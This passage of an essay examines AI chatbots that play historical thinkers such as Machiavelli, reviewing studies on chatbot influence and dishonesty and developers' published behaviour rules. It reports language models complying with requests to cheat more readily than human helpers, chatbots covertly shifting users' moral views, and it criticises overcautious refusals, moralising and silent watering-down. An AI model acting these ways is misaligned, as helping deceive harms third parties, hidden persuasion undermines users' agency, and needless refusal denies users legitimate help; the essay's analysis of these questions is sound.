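The second experiment involved 274 Americans, including a control group that had no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and compulsory military service, which the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss. The rules chatbot raised concern for rules by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and Lyu and colleagues linked this rise to less willingness to vote for any of the 11 policies. The consequences chatbot also changed people's moral judgements, but they found no such link to policy views. The researchers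 suggest that people who think in terms of rules avoid endorsing a change that might be wrong, while people who weigh outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

The policy result is less certain than the change in moral judgements because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign how much they cared about rules. People who care more about rules may also oppose some of these policies for other reasons, such as religion, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

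The experiments also differ from the manager's case. The chatbots argued for two mainstream theories and did not speak as anyone famous. Participants in the first experiment exchanged an average of about 49 messages with them, far more than a manager who asks one question. The participants also didn't arrive with a plan they wanted to justify. Someone looking for permission may need much less persuading, but then the persona may not be what changes his mind. Finally, the researchers measured participants' moral judgments but not their behavior.

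### From an excuse to an act

People can also use a machine as an excuse without changing their moral views. The best-known evidence is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In its main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the result themselves, while others had a machine report it.

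People's honesty depended heavily on how they instructed the machine. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the number themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they just had to set the machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A vague goal let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

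When people openly asked for complete dishonesty, language models were far more likely than human helpers to comply. Adding a specific prohibition to the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it.

The manager's use of the Machiavelli persona differs from the die-roll task in the delegation study. In that task the machine makes the false report, so the person can feel less responsible for it, whereas the manager has to deceive his colleague himself and the persona only supplies a reason. The study's participants also received no argument that cheating was acceptable and heard nothing about a philosopher. In both cases, though, people may behave worse when they can avoid admitting to themselves that their conduct is dishonest.

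*Corrupted by Algorithms?*, which Leib, Köbis and colleagues published in *The Economic Journal* in 2024, is closer to the manager's case because its participants received advice and then acted for themselves. They also reported die rolls for money. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, whether a person or a language model had written it, and whether or not they were told which. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. This weakens the hope that a more faithful Machiavelli would talk the manager out of his plan. The results also suggest that a persona may be no more corrupting than a cynical friend or a bad management book, except that it is available to millions of people at any hour.

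Researchers could test the effect of the thinker's name and style by having people play a game in which lying earns them money at another player's expense. Before the game, each person would see one of four messages: the Machiavelli reply without limits, the Machiavelli reply with limits, the first reply with his name and style removed, or a message that doesn't mention lying. If people lied more after the first message than after the third, the name and style would be increasing the effect of the advice. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in lying from 30 to 40 percent, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group.

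### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the February 2025 version. A model should take an objective point of view by default, but also present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and treat no topic as off limits within its safety rules. Under these rules, a model could explain and defend Machiavelli's view of broken promises if a user asked it to.

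OpenAI replaced that text several times, most recently on October 29, 2026. The latest version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A developer could therefore set up a Machiavelli persona but not use it to remove OpenAI's boundaries.

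Among the new values, faithfulness to the manager's intent is a reason to stay in character, but minimising harm is a reason to consider the colleague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict, but finds the document similar in philosophy and practice to its predecessor. He quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The same approach to the false date would let the model answer as Machiavelli and then ask the manager what he would do if his colleague found out.

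Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own views, so Claude is not lying when it plays a role at a user's request. A company may give Claude a different name and personality but may not instruct it to abandon its principles. On contested political topics, Claude should by default explain the arguments and keep its own opinion to itself.

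In the constitution, Anthropic also writes that it does not want Claude to "playact as a controversial figure in a way that could be hurtful" and embarrass the company. Portraying Machiavelli's views on promises is unlikely to hurt anyone or embarrass Anthropic. A Nietzsche persona that told a disabled user that the weak should perish could do both, even though Nietzsche wrote something very like it. A company can reasonably keep its model from saying that to someone, whether or not the portrayal is accurate.

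The same document criticises excessive caution at length. The faults it lists include refusing to engage with fiction or thought experiments, moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, adding needless disclaimers, and giving the user a watered-down version of a task without saying why. A model would commit the last of these if it turned Machiavelli into a modern management coach without telling the user.

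Published rules are only evidence of what a developer intends. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' rules with 2,360 prompts, using other models as judges. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. All of these models are now old, and doing well at presenting political opinions doesn't show that a model can present Nietzsche's views.

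### The case against too much caution

A model that refuses to speak as Nietzsche, or interrupts him with warnings, also misrepresents him. If the warning comes in his voice, it attributes to him doubts he did not have. Softening a figure's views can even excuse harm, as when the Himmler persona voiced a regret that Himmler never expressed.

Readers also lose a serious challenge to conventional morality, which matters more than the loss of accuracy. Someone can reject the conclusions of Machiavelli, Nietzsche and Rand and still understand that morality better for having had to answer them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and will defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who present them with refutations. A persona can't believe these arguments, but it can argue as if it did. Constant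 disclaimers make it more like the teachers Mill thought were not enough.

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues also suggest that caution is not neutral. The chatbot that argued from moral rules changed people's judgements about as much as the one that argued from consequences, and the researchers could link only the first chatbot's influence to views on policy. A model that attached the same moral lesson to every conversation about Nietzsche could also influence millions of readers. Lyu and colleagues call such influence "moral engineering" when it is hidden, and ask who should decide which principles a model promotes.

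A model playing a persona still doesn't have to help with every plan a user brings. A student who asks Machiavelli to defend chapter 18 is asking about a book, and a warning would add little. The manager has named a real colleague and a lie he may tell that week, so the model has good reason to step out of the role afterwards and talk about the colleague in its own voice. Keeping that comment separate lets the user see which view is Machiavelli's. If the model refused to play Machiavelli, the manager could still find the line about simple men on a page of quotations, but he would be less likely to find the passage calling fraud detestable there.
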